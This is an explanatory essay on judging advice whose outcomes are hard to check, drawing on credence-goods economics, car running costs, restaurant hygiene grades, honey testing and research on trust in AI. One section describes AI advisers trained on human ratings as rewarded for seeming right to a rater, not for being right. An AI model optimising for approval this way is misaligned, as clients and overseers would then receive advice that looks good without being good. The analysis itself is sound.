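# Trusting advisers on decisions whose outcomes cannot be readily checked

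## What it means to check advice by its outcome

An adviser recommends something, and a client decides and lives with the result. Either may be a person or an AI system. A mechanic advises a driver, a doctor advises a patient, and a chatbot advises someone choosing a pension. The client can check the advice by following it and seeing what happens. This works well for some advice, but for much of it the client never finds out whether it was good, finds out too late, or sees a result that would have looked the same if the advice had been poor. Economists have been classifying these cases since the 1970s, and their classes are the usual starting point.

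### Search, experience and credence

Phillip Nelson drew the original distinction between what a buyer can find out before paying and what she cannot in 1970. *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of a "search quality", which the buyer can judge by looking, and the taste of canned tuna as an "experience quality", which she learns by eating it. She notices in the shop if a seller has exaggerated the style of a dress, but she discovers an exaggeration about the tuna's taste only after paying. Nelson argued that her main power is then to choose not to buy the tuna again.

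She has that power only if she learned something from the first can. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use a car that will not run. The car needs either oil or a new engine, and the mechanic supplies one or the other. The car runs again in three of the four possible combinations, including the one where the driver needed oil but bought an engine. Only the driver who needed an engine but got oil discovers afterwards both what she needed and what she received. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, likewise say that the customer can judge whether the service was sufficient but not whether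 it was necessary.

Economists do not all mean the same thing by "credence good". Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, separate two strands of work. In the first, clients do not know what they need but can feel the benefit of what they get, as with the car. In the second, clients know what they want, such as organic food or dolphin-safe tuna, but cannot observe whether they got it.

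Tuna has now appeared as an example on both sides because a shopper can read the size of the can on the shelf, learn the taste at lunch, and never learn how the boat fished. The three classes therefore sort questions about a good rather than whole goods, and someone who recommends a brand of tuna may be easy to check on one question and nearly impossible to check on another.

### Five obstacles

At least five obstacles can keep a client from judging a credence good. The term does not distinguish between them, but they call for different remedies.

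The simplest obstacle to checking advice by its outcome is delay. A worker who picks a pension plan at thirty learns at sixty-five what it pays, too late to change the choice. The adviser has probably retired by then as well.

Outcomes are also noisy, because they depend on luck as well as on the advice. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed anything. Luck can also make bad advice look good, as when a reckless share tip makes money.

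Some results are available at once and don't depend on luck, but cost too much to measure. A laboratory can establish whether a bottle of olive oil contains cheaper oil, but hardly anyone will pay to test one bottle. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) cites the economist Cathy Wessells, who notes that buyers of credence goods cannot practically run laboratory tests, so they tend to rely on an independent certifier. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, finds that cheaper checking does not always help the client in a model where an expert sets prices and the client can then pay to verify the recommendation. The client gains nothing when verification is prohibitively expensive, because she wastefully rejects recommendations, and nothing when it is free, because the expert captures the whole benefit through the price. She does best somewhere in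 between. This theoretical result applies to one kind of market and concerns who gets the gain from good advice, so it does not show that checks fail to detect bad advice.

A fourth obstacle is that the client may have the evidence but be unable to interpret it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the folk wisdom that a customer should ask a mechanic who replaces a part to put the old one in the trunk. The old part shows that something came out of the car. It may also show whether the part was worn out, but only to someone who knows what a worn one looks like. The new part doesn't help, since (as Emons notes) brake shoes that a mechanic changes too early work just as well as those he changes on time.

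The last obstacle is that the client sees the result of the option she chose but never the result of the other. A nurse who is fairly content with her work cannot find out whether she would have been happier as a teacher. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) describes a milder version, in which the client knows which service she received but often not whether a cheaper one would have been enough. In a repair shop, an expert can often find that out by examining the old part, but nobody can examine the career the nurse didn't have. The best available substitute is to look at similar people who chose the other option, though whether they were really similar is open to dispute.

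### Verifiable tasks

A task is verifiable if someone who could not have produced the answer can check it easily, reliably and early. For example, most people would need a good while to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,633. But anyone given the answer, 89 and 97, can multiply the two and be certain within a minute, without trusting the person who supplied them.

A decision counts as hard to check if at least one of the five obstacles seriously interferes with checking its outcome. The table below grades six cases. The grades are rough judgements, and someone could reasonably set several of them one level higher or lower.

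| Case | Delay | Noise | Cost of measurement | Client cannot read the result | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sum | None | None | None | No | None |
| A restaurant's taste | None | Slight: the cook's off night | The price of a meal | No | Slight: she can eat elsewhere tomorrow |
| A food's purity | Little, once a laboratory has the sample | Slight: batches differ | High | Yes, without a laboratory | None |
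| A car's fuel bill | Months | Some: weather, traffic, fuel prices | Low: keep the receipts | No | Yes: the other car's bill |
| A pension plan | Decades | High | Low | Partly: fees and risk are hard to see | Partial: other plans publish their returns |
| A career choice | Years | High | High: there is no agreed measure | Partly | Nearly total |

The rows for food purity and careers show that the single label "credence" is too coarse. It covers both, but paying for laboratory tests would largely solve the problem of checking food purity and would not help anyone check career advice.

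A client who buys a car on an adviser's recommendation can read her fuel bill to the penny, but she can't judge from it whether the advice was good, because she has no bill for the car she turned down. How hard the advice is to check depends on exactly what the adviser claimed. If the claim was "This car will cost you less than 150 a month in fuel", a year of receipts can settle it. The same receipts are relevant to the claim "This is the cheapest car for you", but they can't settle it.

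### Checking an answer and checking an adviser

Besides checking a single answer, a client can test the adviser. The client collects the adviser's answers that somebody has been able to check, and uses that track record to decide how far to believe the next answer, which nobody can check yet. People often judge brands this way, as when someone who dislikes one can of tuna refuses to buy another from the same brand.

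Judging advisers by their whole record instead of by single answers helps a lot with noise. One toothache shows nothing about a dentist, but if her patients come back in pain twice as often as similar patients of the dentist down the road, that is evidence. A record helps less with delay, since a complete record on thirty-year pensions describes how an adviser worked thirty years ago. It does not help at all if nobody could tell whether the results in it were good. If a driver has used the same garage for ten years and her car has always run afterwards, the garage's record is spotless, but it would look the same if the garage had sold her three engines she did not need. It is also a large assumption that success on checkable questions carries over to the others.

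Economists who study credence goods use "verifiability" in a much narrower sense than checking advice by its outcome. They mean that the client can see, and prove, which service the seller delivered. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car with a leaking cooler, where the mechanic may replace the whole cooler or only its gasket. If the owner can verify the repair in this sense, the mechanic cannot fit a gasket and bill her for a cooler, but she still does not know whether a gasket would have been enough. Dulleck and colleagues state that verifiability rules out charging for work not done but still allows both too much treatment and too little.

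Advice is nearly always verifiable in the economists' sense, because the client can read or hear it and so knows exactly which recommendation she received. (She may not know how much work went into it, a complication that Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention and set aside.) But she has no way to tell whether the recommendation was right.

### Calibration

When an adviser states her confidence as a number, the client can also test her calibration, which is how closely her stated confidence matches how often she is right. Suppose she makes 50 claims and gives each an 80% chance of being true. If 40 are true, she is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are true, she was right 60% of the time, and a client who knows this can discount her stated confidence accordingly.

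No single claim could have revealed the problem, since an 80% claim should fail one time in five. A short record can also be misleading. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated adviser who makes ten of them at 80% will get six or fewer right about one time in eight. With 50 claims, the chance of getting 30 or fewer right falls to roughly one in a thousand.

A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing much. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200. One forecaster says "30%" every morning and is perfectly calibrated. Another says "90%" on 50 mornings, and it rains on 45 of those days; she says "10%" on the other 150, and it rains on 15. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are far more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Measuring either forecaster's calibration requires knowing whether it rained on each of the 200 days, so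 calibration runs into the same five obstacles wherever outcomes are unavailable.

### AI advisers and the score they learn from

Checking also affects how AI advisers are made. Developers train these systems partly by reward, which means scoring their answers and making the high-scoring kind more likely. Where an automatic check exists, a computer does the scoring, for instance by comparing the solution of a maths problem with the known answer or by running code against tests. Most client questions have no such check, so developers rely on people who compare answers and say which they prefer. Often they also train a second model to predict those preferences so that it can score answers in bulk. Training with an automatic check rewards a system for passing the check, which on a well-built maths problem comes close to rewarding it for being right, whereas training on ratings rewards it for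 seeming right to a rater. A rater who compares two answers about a pension is in much the same position as the client, because both answers may look plausible and the outcome is thirty years away. The economics paper *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats AI systems that give medical, financial or legal advice as new participants in credence-goods markets.

In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research organisation Ought, described trusting human advisers and trusting machine advisers as a single problem. His written version, Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, begins with a person deciding between glasses and laser eye surgery. Many experts could help her, but suppose they care only about the score she gives their answers, which might be money for a human expert or a reward signal for a learning system. The problem is whether she can arrange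 the scoring so that they help her as much as experts who cared about her would, even when she cannot tell good work from bad.

Stuhlmüller said that advice is hard to check by its outcome because outcomes may take many years to arrive and can be difficult to interpret even then. Someone seeking advice cannot simply score the results, so she has reason to score the experts' reasoning instead. But she consulted them because they know more than she does, so she cannot easily check all of their reasoning either.

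He contrasts "closed" tasks, such as persuading Bob to buy a book, with "open-ended" ones, such as finding a book that will help Bob, where working out what success means is a large part of the job. This differs slightly from the distinction between verifiable tasks and the rest. Working out what success means is a separate difficulty from the five obstacles, which all assume that the client knows what she wants. Some of his closed tasks are also less closed than they look. He includes raising a company's revenue because anyone can see whether revenue went up, but noise and the lack of a comparison make it hard to tell whether the adviser's plan caused the increase.

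The statement needs two qualifications. First, Stuhlmüller wrote that developers knew how to train machine learning only where they had clear metrics or could easily give feedback. AI systems now answer open-ended questions fluently and in great numbers, so the gap he saw between what machines would and would not attempt has largely closed. But clients still cannot readily score those answers, and that difficulty was the core of his argument. Second, the expert who cares only about the score is a deliberate simplification. Most doctors care about more than the fee, and Ought accepts that some assumptions about experts are eventually necessary, but it aimed for a method that needed as few as possible.

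Some advice is much easier to score than other advice, as an example from Ought shows. A client asks two experts whether to have surgery. One says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. The other says yes, because the costs avoided and time saved over ten years will justify it. The client has no basis for rewarding one over the other. But if she asks which considerations come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts and again gets two conflicting answers, she can read the posts and see which answer is better.

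## Two examples: food quality and car running costs

A buyer can check some things about honey and cars but not others. A shopper can taste whether she likes a honey, but she will probably never know whether it contains added sugar syrup. A driver can work out what she spends on fuel from her receipts, but to learn whether her car needs more repairs than the one she turned down, she would need repair bills from far more cars than she will ever own.

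The table splits food quality into five parts and running costs into four.

| Part | Who can check it | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | The eater | At the meal | By eating |
| Safety | Health inspectors; doctors who report illness | At an inspection, or after people fall ill | Kitchen visits, food samples, counts of cases |
| Purity | A laboratory | Once it has a sample | Chemical tests for known additions |
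| Origin | A laboratory in part, otherwise an auditor | Before or after sale | Pollen and chemistry; delivery records |
| Long-term effect on health | Researchers who follow many people | After decades | Comparing people who eat differently |
| Fuel | The owner | Within months | Receipts and distance driven |
| Repairs | Whoever holds bills for many cars | After years | Averages by model, age and mileage |
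| Insurance | The buyer | Before she buys | Quotes for both cars |
| Loss of value | The owner exactly, the buyer roughly | At resale, or beforehand | Sale price; prices of older cars of the same model |

### What owners know about their own costs

Many car owners never work out even the costs they could calculate. Andor and colleagues (2020), in *Running a car costs much more than people think*, surveyed German car owners about their spending. According to a passage quoted in Jalopnik's *You're Probably Underestimating How Much Your Car Is Costing You*, the 6,233 respondents were on average almost exactly right about fuel but severely underestimated loss of value, repairs, and tax and insurance. ScienceBlog reports that they underestimated total costs by 52%.

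Forgetting explains part of it. Shier, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *Underestimation of the costs of owning and running a car*, note that 96% of the German owners had considered fuel in their estimates and only 15% had considered all four kinds of cost. Even for that 15%, industry figures were 53% higher than the owners' estimates, a gap of €161 a month. (The 52% and the 53% look alike but have different bases. If the cost is 53% above the estimate, the estimate is about 35% below the cost, so owners who thought of everything did do better.)

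The German comparison took its "actual" costs from industry figures, not from each owner's spending, so an owner with an unusually reliable car might have been right. Shier and colleagues avoided this problem by asking Irish drivers first for a single guess at their costs over the past year and then for each kind of spending, such as tyres, tolls and parking. Removing the most extreme answers left 734 drivers. The median guess was €2,000, while the median itemised total was €2,923, or €3,803 with loss of value included, and 72% of drivers had guessed too low. The itemised totals also came from memory, so they may still be too low, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed. But the totals are close to an estimate from British household spending data.

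This matters for anyone who asks a neighbour whether a car is cheap to run. The neighbour has paid every bill, but her impression is probably based mostly on what she spends on fuel.

### Fuel

Before she buys, a driver can compare the two cars' official consumption figures, which come from a standard test. The European Union has used the WLTP test since 2017, and since 2021 new cars there have also carried a meter that records their fuel use and distance on the road. According to the European Environment Agency, the European Commission uses the meter data to calculate the gap between real and official values. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reports that in the first batch of data, from 617,194 cars, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more carbon dioxide than their official values and diesel cars 18.1% more. Emissions are proportional to the fuel burned, so the gap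 in fuel use is about the same.

An error of that size makes a buyer's fuel budget wrong, but it doesn't necessarily lead her to choose the wrong car. If two petrol cars both use 24% more than their labels state, the one with the better label is still cheaper to fuel. She can choose wrongly when the error differs between the cars she is comparing, and it is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which have both a combustion engine and a battery that can be charged from the mains. The Driven's *Real-world fuel consumption of plug-in hybrids is 300% higher than official ratings* (2026) puts their average use at 5.9 litres per 100 kilometres, against an official 1.6 to 1.7. (That is about three and a half times the official value, whereas "300% higher" would be four times.) Cars with only a combustion engine average about 7 litres. A buyer who relies on the label would therefore expect a plug-in hybrid's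 fuel bill to be about a quarter of an ordinary car's, but on average it is about five-sixths, before she pays for electricity.

The real-world average is not quite the figure she needs either. A driver who plugs in every night and makes short trips may come close to the official figure, while one who never plugs in will be well above the average. The meters record how far each car drives in each mode, so a sufficiently detailed register could show her the consumption of drivers who charge about as often as she expects to. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2026) uses meter readings from about 8 million cars. In a sample that large, chance hardly affects the average, but drivers still differ from one another as much as before.

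She also cannot learn the size of the gap once and apply it to every later car. The gap for petrol and diesel cars has been growing again since 2022, according to Dutch fuel-card records in the Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025).

Accurate figures can also mislead if they are given in a poor unit. American labels give miles per gallon (mpg). Over 10,000 miles, a driver who replaces a 10 mpg car with a 20 mpg car cuts her fuel use from 1,000 gallons to 500. If she replaces a 25 mpg car with a 50 mpg car, she cuts it from 400 gallons to 200. The first change saves 300 gallons more, but the second looks better because it adds 25 mpg rather than 10. Psychologists call this mistake the miles-per-gallon illusion. Fuel used is distance divided by mpg, so each extra mile per gallon saves less than the one before. The illusion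 disappears if labels give gallons per 100 miles, because drivers can then find the saving by subtraction. The first change goes from 10 to 5 and the second from 4 to 2. European labels already work this way, using litres per 100 kilometres.

Car buyers seem to undervalue fuel economy even when they have the figures. In *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2021) studied a natural experiment in the United States, where Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of about 1.6 million vehicles. The companies blamed a "procedural error" and immediately changed the ratings on websites and dealers' lots. Since the cars themselves stayed the same, any change in price should reflect the value buyers put on fuel economy. The prices of the affected models fell by 1.2%, or just under $300, according to NBER's *Car Buyers Seem to Undervalue Fuel Economy*. In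 their 2019 draft, the economists calculated that buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equal to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price.

They conclude that buyers are short-sighted. But some buyers may already have heard from owners that the cars fell short of their ratings. Those buyers would have learned less from the correction than it seems, and the true response to fuel costs would be larger. Still, the national news media covered the correction widely, and such a small price response suggests at least that publishing a checked figure does not ensure that buyers fully account for it.

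### Repairs

Repair bills are much more irregular than fuel bills. Only 112 of the Irish drivers reported an emergency repair in the past year, and they paid €583 on average. Emergency repairs, routine servicing and tyres together averaged roughly €340 a year per driver, counting drivers who reported nothing as zero. If the three kinds of bill are unrelated, the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual bills spread around the average, is roughly €400, more than the average itself.

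Suppose that car model A costs $600 a year in repairs on average and model B costs $800, with a standard deviation of $900 for one car in one year. Over ten years, model B would cost $2,000 more on average, which is worth knowing before choosing.

A driver who owned one of each model for a year could hardly detect the true difference in running costs. The standard error, which is roughly how far a measured difference typically falls from the true one, is $900 × √2, or about $1,270. If bills followed a bell curve, model A would come out cheaper about 56% of the time. Real bills fit a bell curve less well, because a few are enormous. Most drivers have less evidence than a year's bills for each car, because they have no bills for the car they turned down.

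Now suppose that somebody compiles a register of bills from many owners. With *n* car-years of each model, the standard error of the difference is 900 × √(2/*n*), which falls to $100 when *n* is 162. The true difference of $200 is then twice the standard error, so the register will put the two models in the right order about 98 times in 100. The size of the difference will still be uncertain, because the measured value could easily be anything from almost nothing to $400. Detecting a difference of $50 as clearly would take about 2,600 car-years of each model.

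The calculation assumes that the bills are independent, but bills from the same car are not, since a badly built car keeps breaking down. Ten years of bills from 16 cars therefore provide less information than one year of bills from 162. The calculation also assumes that the two models have similar owners. If people who drive long distances prefer model B, then B will have higher bills even if it is just as well made, and collecting more bills will make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The person who keeps the register can reduce this error by comparing cars of the same age and mileage, but she cannot match them on things she did not record, such as how hard people brake. She also can't tell from a bill whether the car needed the repair.

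Like records of pension advice, repair records go out of date, because the manufacturer may have changed the engine since they were compiled. A used-car buyer has less of this problem, because she can look up how older examples of the same version of the car have held up.

### Insurance and loss of value

Insurance is the one running cost that the buyer can easily compare between the car she chooses and the one she rejects. She can get a quote on each before choosing, so she will know both prices for the first year. But she doesn't learn how the insurer will treat her if she makes a claim, and most customers find that out rarely or never.

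Loss of value is a large cost that owners are never billed for. Adding it to the Irish drivers' costs raised the median by €880 a year. An owner learns the exact amount when she sells, but a buyer can estimate it beforehand by looking up what five-year-old cars of both models sell for now and what they cost new. This comparison is free and draws on many sales. The estimate will be wrong if the market changes in the meantime, for instance because a fuel tax makes one kind of engine unpopular. Averaging over more sales does not reduce that risk, because the change affects every car of that model.

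### Restaurant hygiene

A diner can judge her meal but usually can't see the kitchen. If she falls ill, she can't be sure the meal was the cause, because she may have eaten in several places before the symptoms began. Staying well is only weak evidence that the kitchen is clean, because a dirty kitchen does not make everyone ill every night.

Los Angeles County tried to help diners in 1998 by introducing hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. Before then, only 25% of the restaurants had the equivalent of an A, according to Choices, an economics magazine. In 2003, Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that the cards raised restaurants' inspection scores, made customers more sensitive to hygiene, and reduced hospital cases of foodborne illness by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant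 Hygiene Grading*, found that officials and commentators cited the 20% result in 61% of the debates they identified over whether to adopt such grades.

Ho and colleagues had believed it themselves. While planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and the surrounding King County, they found that hospital cases fluctuate so much that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles averaged 1,701 confirmed salmonella illnesses a year, compared with 213 hospital cases.

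The longer records showed that one of the worst salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the cards appeared. Contamination at one large egg ranch seems to have been the main cause. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, after hospital cases had peaked in Los Angeles, so the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the cards. Neighbouring Orange County also had the outbreak but never graded its restaurants. Between 1997 and 1998, reported salmonella fell by about 41% there and by about 20% in Los Angeles.

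Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, repeating the original calculation as if the other counties of Southern California had introduced the cards. None of them had changed its grading at the time, yet the test found nearly the same "effect". The original statistical model also relied on the false assumption that, outside Los Angeles, foodborne illness and other digestive disorders followed the same trend, when one was falling and the other rising. Once Ho and colleagues corrected this and accounted for the outbreak, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

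Jin and Leslie replied in the same journal. They maintained that hospital cases had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such a spillover should have been strongest in Los Angeles and reached the other counties gradually. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each only once or twice a year, so the cards took time to go up. Yet the supposed effect appears at full size throughout Southern California in the first quarter of 1998.

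Handan-Nader and Ho have the stronger argument, because the outbreak explains both the timing and the geography, while the spillover explains neither. The claim that the cards reduced illness therefore lacks good support, though they may still have prevented some, since an effect of a few per cent could easily go undetected in such erratic data. The 2019 reanalysis did not dispute the other two findings, so the evidence that the cards changed restaurants' scores and customers' choices still stands.

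Nobody could observe Los Angeles in 1998 without the cards, so any estimate of their effect depended on choosing other places that resembled it. The dispute shows how hard that choice is, even with the hospital records of an entire state.

A diner may care more about whether an A means a safer dinner than about whether grading improves public health. The evidence on the diner's question is modestly encouraging. barfblog's *Make it mandatory* describes British research in which hygiene scores were associated with microbiological contamination in food samples from the same premises. In King County, critical violations predicted outbreaks, but the *Supplemental Appendix* to a paper on the county's grading system describes their predictive power as relatively low. Inspectors also disagree with one another, and Ho concluded in earlier work that they varied enough in New York to make its grades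 unreliable. So a grade is some evidence about the kitchen, but weaker evidence about whether a particular meal is safe.

### Honey

The purity of honey seems easier to check, because a laboratory can test for it directly. Sugar syrup costs less than honey, and a shopper may not taste the difference. But sugars from plants such as maize and cane contain carbon isotopes in different proportions from those in most nectar, which a laboratory can measure.

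The Joint Research Centre's *EU Coordinated action to deter certain fraudulent practices in the honey sector*, published in 2023, covers 320 consignments of imported honey. National authorities picked the consignments at random, and the Centre, which is the European Commission's research service, tested them by several methods. It classed 147 (46%) as suspicious, compared with about 14% in an earlier round from 2015 to 2017.

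These results don't show that honey fraud tripled. Chance would typically move a result based on 320 consignments by only about three percentage points, so it doesn't explain the difference. But the later tests were better at detecting syrup, which the Centre gives as a possible reason for the difference, according to Ingredients Network. The later round also covered only imports, while the earlier one took 2,264 samples from all the member states as well as Norway and Switzerland. A "suspicious" consignment has not been proven to be adulterated, and the 46% figure applies to import consignments, not to jars in a shop. The European Commission's *Frequency of honey adulteration*, a page last updated in August 2025, presents both rounds and calls adulteration widespread, which the evidence supports better than it supports any exact percentage.

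The tests do little to help a shopper choose a jar of honey. They covered consignments, and a consignment may end up in thousands of jars under several brands. The Commission strongly suspected that much of the suspicious honey was still on the market. Unless someone traces a result to a brand and publishes it, the shopper knows that buying honey is risky but not which jar to avoid. Random testing could still help her indirectly by making fraud riskier for importers, who cannot predict which consignments a laboratory will examine.

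Origin is even harder to check. The investigation also found labels with false origins, and chemical tests are less conclusive in these cases because honey from two sides of a border can be practically identical. An auditor can compare what a packer bought with what it sold, but this check depends on accurate paperwork.

### Long-term effects of food

The last part of food quality is the one that nobody can check for an individual. Suppose, in another invented example, that a diet lowers the risk of a heart attack over twenty years from 10% to 8%. That is a worthwhile benefit, but of every 100 people who follow the diet, at least 90 would have avoided a heart attack anyway, about eight will have one despite it, and nobody can identify the other two or so, who avoided one because of the diet.

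Researchers could detect the benefit by comparing large groups. For the difference to be twice its standard error, they would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for the full twenty years, assuming everyone sticks to their diet. If people choose their own diets, those who choose the healthier one may also smoke less and earn more. This is the same problem as with the long-distance drivers who prefer model B. Assigning diets at random would solve it, but few people will eat what a researcher tells them to for two decades. So an adviser who recommends a food for its long-term benefits is nearly always relying on shorter trials or disputable comparisons.

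### What pooling, tests and labels remove

Pooling deals best with noise and does nothing about delay. A register of repair bills can reveal a difference that no single owner could see. It also includes people who bought the other car, so it partly supplies the missing comparison. How well it does so depends on how similar the two groups of buyers are, and the Los Angeles case shows how badly a comparison can mislead when the groups differ.

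A government can pay for laboratory tests on behalf of millions of buyers, so that they don't each have to pay for their own. The chemists also interpret evidence that a buyer could not interpret herself. However, a test detects only the substances it is designed to find, so a seller who knows which syrups it can detect has a reason to switch to another.

A label gives the client the answer before she pays, without her having to read the evidence. But she has to see it, and sellers may prefer not to show it. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that when Maricopa County in Arizona made hygiene grades voluntary, restaurants disclosed them only 58% of the time. Where the label appears can also matter. Dai and Luca (2018) found in *Digitizing Disclosure* that posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants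 with low scores, relative to those with higher scores.

All three remedies also require the client to trust someone new, either the keeper of the register, the laboratory or the office that issues the label. This is often worthwhile, because an outsider can repeat a laboratory test or recalculate an average, as Ho and colleagues did with the hospital records. An adviser who recommends model A can point to the register, which the client can check before she spends anything. If he recommends a diet because it will keep her healthy at eighty, she can check the studies he cites, but neither of them can look up whether it will work for her.

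## Whether a good record on checkable questions justifies trust on the rest

Suppose a driver has asked the same adviser about cars for years. His fuel estimates have been close to her receipts, and now he tells her which of two cars will need fewer repairs over the next ten years. She can't check that, so she relies on his record. Written out in full, her reasoning has four premises:

1. The adviser was right on the questions that somebody checked.
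2. The unchecked questions call for the same skill.
3. The adviser is as careful and honest where he expects no check.
4. The client reads the record correctly.

She concludes that he deserves about as much trust on the unchecked questions as he has earned on the checked ones.

Even the first premise needs care, because an adviser can often be right without knowing anything. If nine in ten cars of a certain age get through the year without a major repair, an adviser who calls every car sound will be right 90% of the time without looking at any of them. An adviser can also be lucky. If 1,000 share tipsters each guess ten times whether a price will rise or fall, about one of them will get all ten right, and that is the one clients will hear about. A client can guard against both problems by asking how well a simple rule would have done and how many advisers started out. But passing these tests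 only shows that an adviser is good at the questions somebody checked.

### Skill and feedback

People learn most practical skills by trying something and seeing how it turns out. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were often excellent, while Kahneman had studied experts whose confident predictions were often poor. They agreed on two conditions. The field must be regular enough that the available cues indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback good enough to learn those cues.

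A professional may meet both conditions in one part of a job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be good with hard figures such as the money customers owe, but much worse at reading signs of fraud. They add that professionals often don't know where their skill ends, so an adviser may be just as confident on questions he hasn't learned to answer as on those he has.

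Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in Experts*, found a similar pattern across whole professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters had performed well in research on expert judgement, and clinical psychologists, court judges and stockbrokers poorly. Feedback was one of several differences between the tasks. The successful experts also tended to face similar problems repeatedly, and to judge physical things more than human behaviour. The comparison fits the view that skill needs feedback, but it can't show how much of the difference in performance is due to feedback.

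A good record on questions that are easy to check may not justify trust on questions that are hard to check, because the adviser may get feedback only on the easy ones. A nutritionist learns within a week whether her clients like a recipe, but she never learns which of them avoided a heart attack because of it, so her success with recipes is no evidence that she has learned anything about heart disease from her clients.

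She may have learned about it elsewhere, though. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which an expert builds from her own cases. An adviser can also rely on outcomes that other people recorded. An actuary can estimate how long a pension must last without tracking her own clients until they die, because she has tables of deaths. Likewise, the car adviser does not need ten years of his own repair bills if he has a good register. The same-skill premise is plausible if somebody has seen how this kind of advice turns out and the adviser uses what they learned. If nobody has, the adviser is extrapolating, however good he is at everything else.

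Experience can also give an adviser false confidence, as Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) explained in *Confidence in Judgment*. Like a client, he rarely sees how the rejected options turn out. Suppose an adviser looks over 100 used cars, of which 80 are sound, and recommends 20. He has no skill, so he does no better than chance, and 16 of the 20 turn out to be sound. His clients don't buy the other 80, so he never learns that 64 of those were sound too. He remembers being right 16 times out of 20 and concludes that he can spot a good car.

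What buyers do after taking the advice can improve the results further. If buyers who pay for an inspection also tend to service their cars on time, perhaps 18 of the 20 will run well, and the adviser will take credit for the effect of the servicing. His record is accurate but omits the cars he rejected. Without knowing how those would have run, he can't tell whether his judgement adds anything, and more years of the same experience will only make him more confident.

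### Skill in AI systems

Clients have at least a rough idea of which skills go together in human advisers. For example, someone who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly solve an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people make the same assumption about AI systems, and whether it misleads them, in *Human Learning about AI*.

Researchers gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to ordinary people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT did worse than people on the problems that people found easy. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Other participants still expected ChatGPT to struggle with the problems that people find hard, though only about half as strongly as they expected this of another person. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an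 easy problem than a hard one.

ChatGPT 3.5 is an old system, and its scores are weak evidence about current ones. The finding about people is more likely to last, and a second experiment showed that the pattern can persist even when people see a lot of evidence. Participants made 60 choices about whether a person or the AI should attempt a problem, half of them from a "blue" set and half from a "green" one, and after each choice they learned whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use people for blue and the AI for green. But 34% of the 59 participants who dealt with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers ended up giving it both sets, compared with 15% of the 58 who dealt with a nameless "black box". The groups were small, but the participants who gave the AI both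 sets could have corrected their mistake using the results they saw. A client who never sees the results has even less chance of correcting it.

The same habit can also make people trust an AI system too little. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. The researchers paired real conversations in which two users had asked the same thing in different words and received answers that parents rated as equally useless, but one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Neither advice on where in the car to fit the seat nor advice on baby food would help, but a person could have misheard the question and made only the first mistake.

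The researchers showed 451 current or expectant parents the understandable mistakes and another 454 the strange ones. Trust fell in both groups, but the drop was 75% larger among those who saw the strange mistakes. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or one to parenting articles, and 49% of the first group chose the chatbot compared with 39% of the second. Later, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second actually used it. (That is only about 15 people against 6, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.)

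Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its true accuracy cannot explain why one group trusted it less. Most of Dewey's answers are highly useful, according to Dreyfuss and Raux. A strange mistake by a human adviser would be good evidence of confusion or carelessness, and the parents seem to have read Dewey's mistakes the same way.

Clients need evidence about which abilities occur together in an AI system, because their experience of people is a poor guide. How far training on checkable tasks improves the system's other advice is a separate empirical question.

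### An adviser who is reliable only when checked

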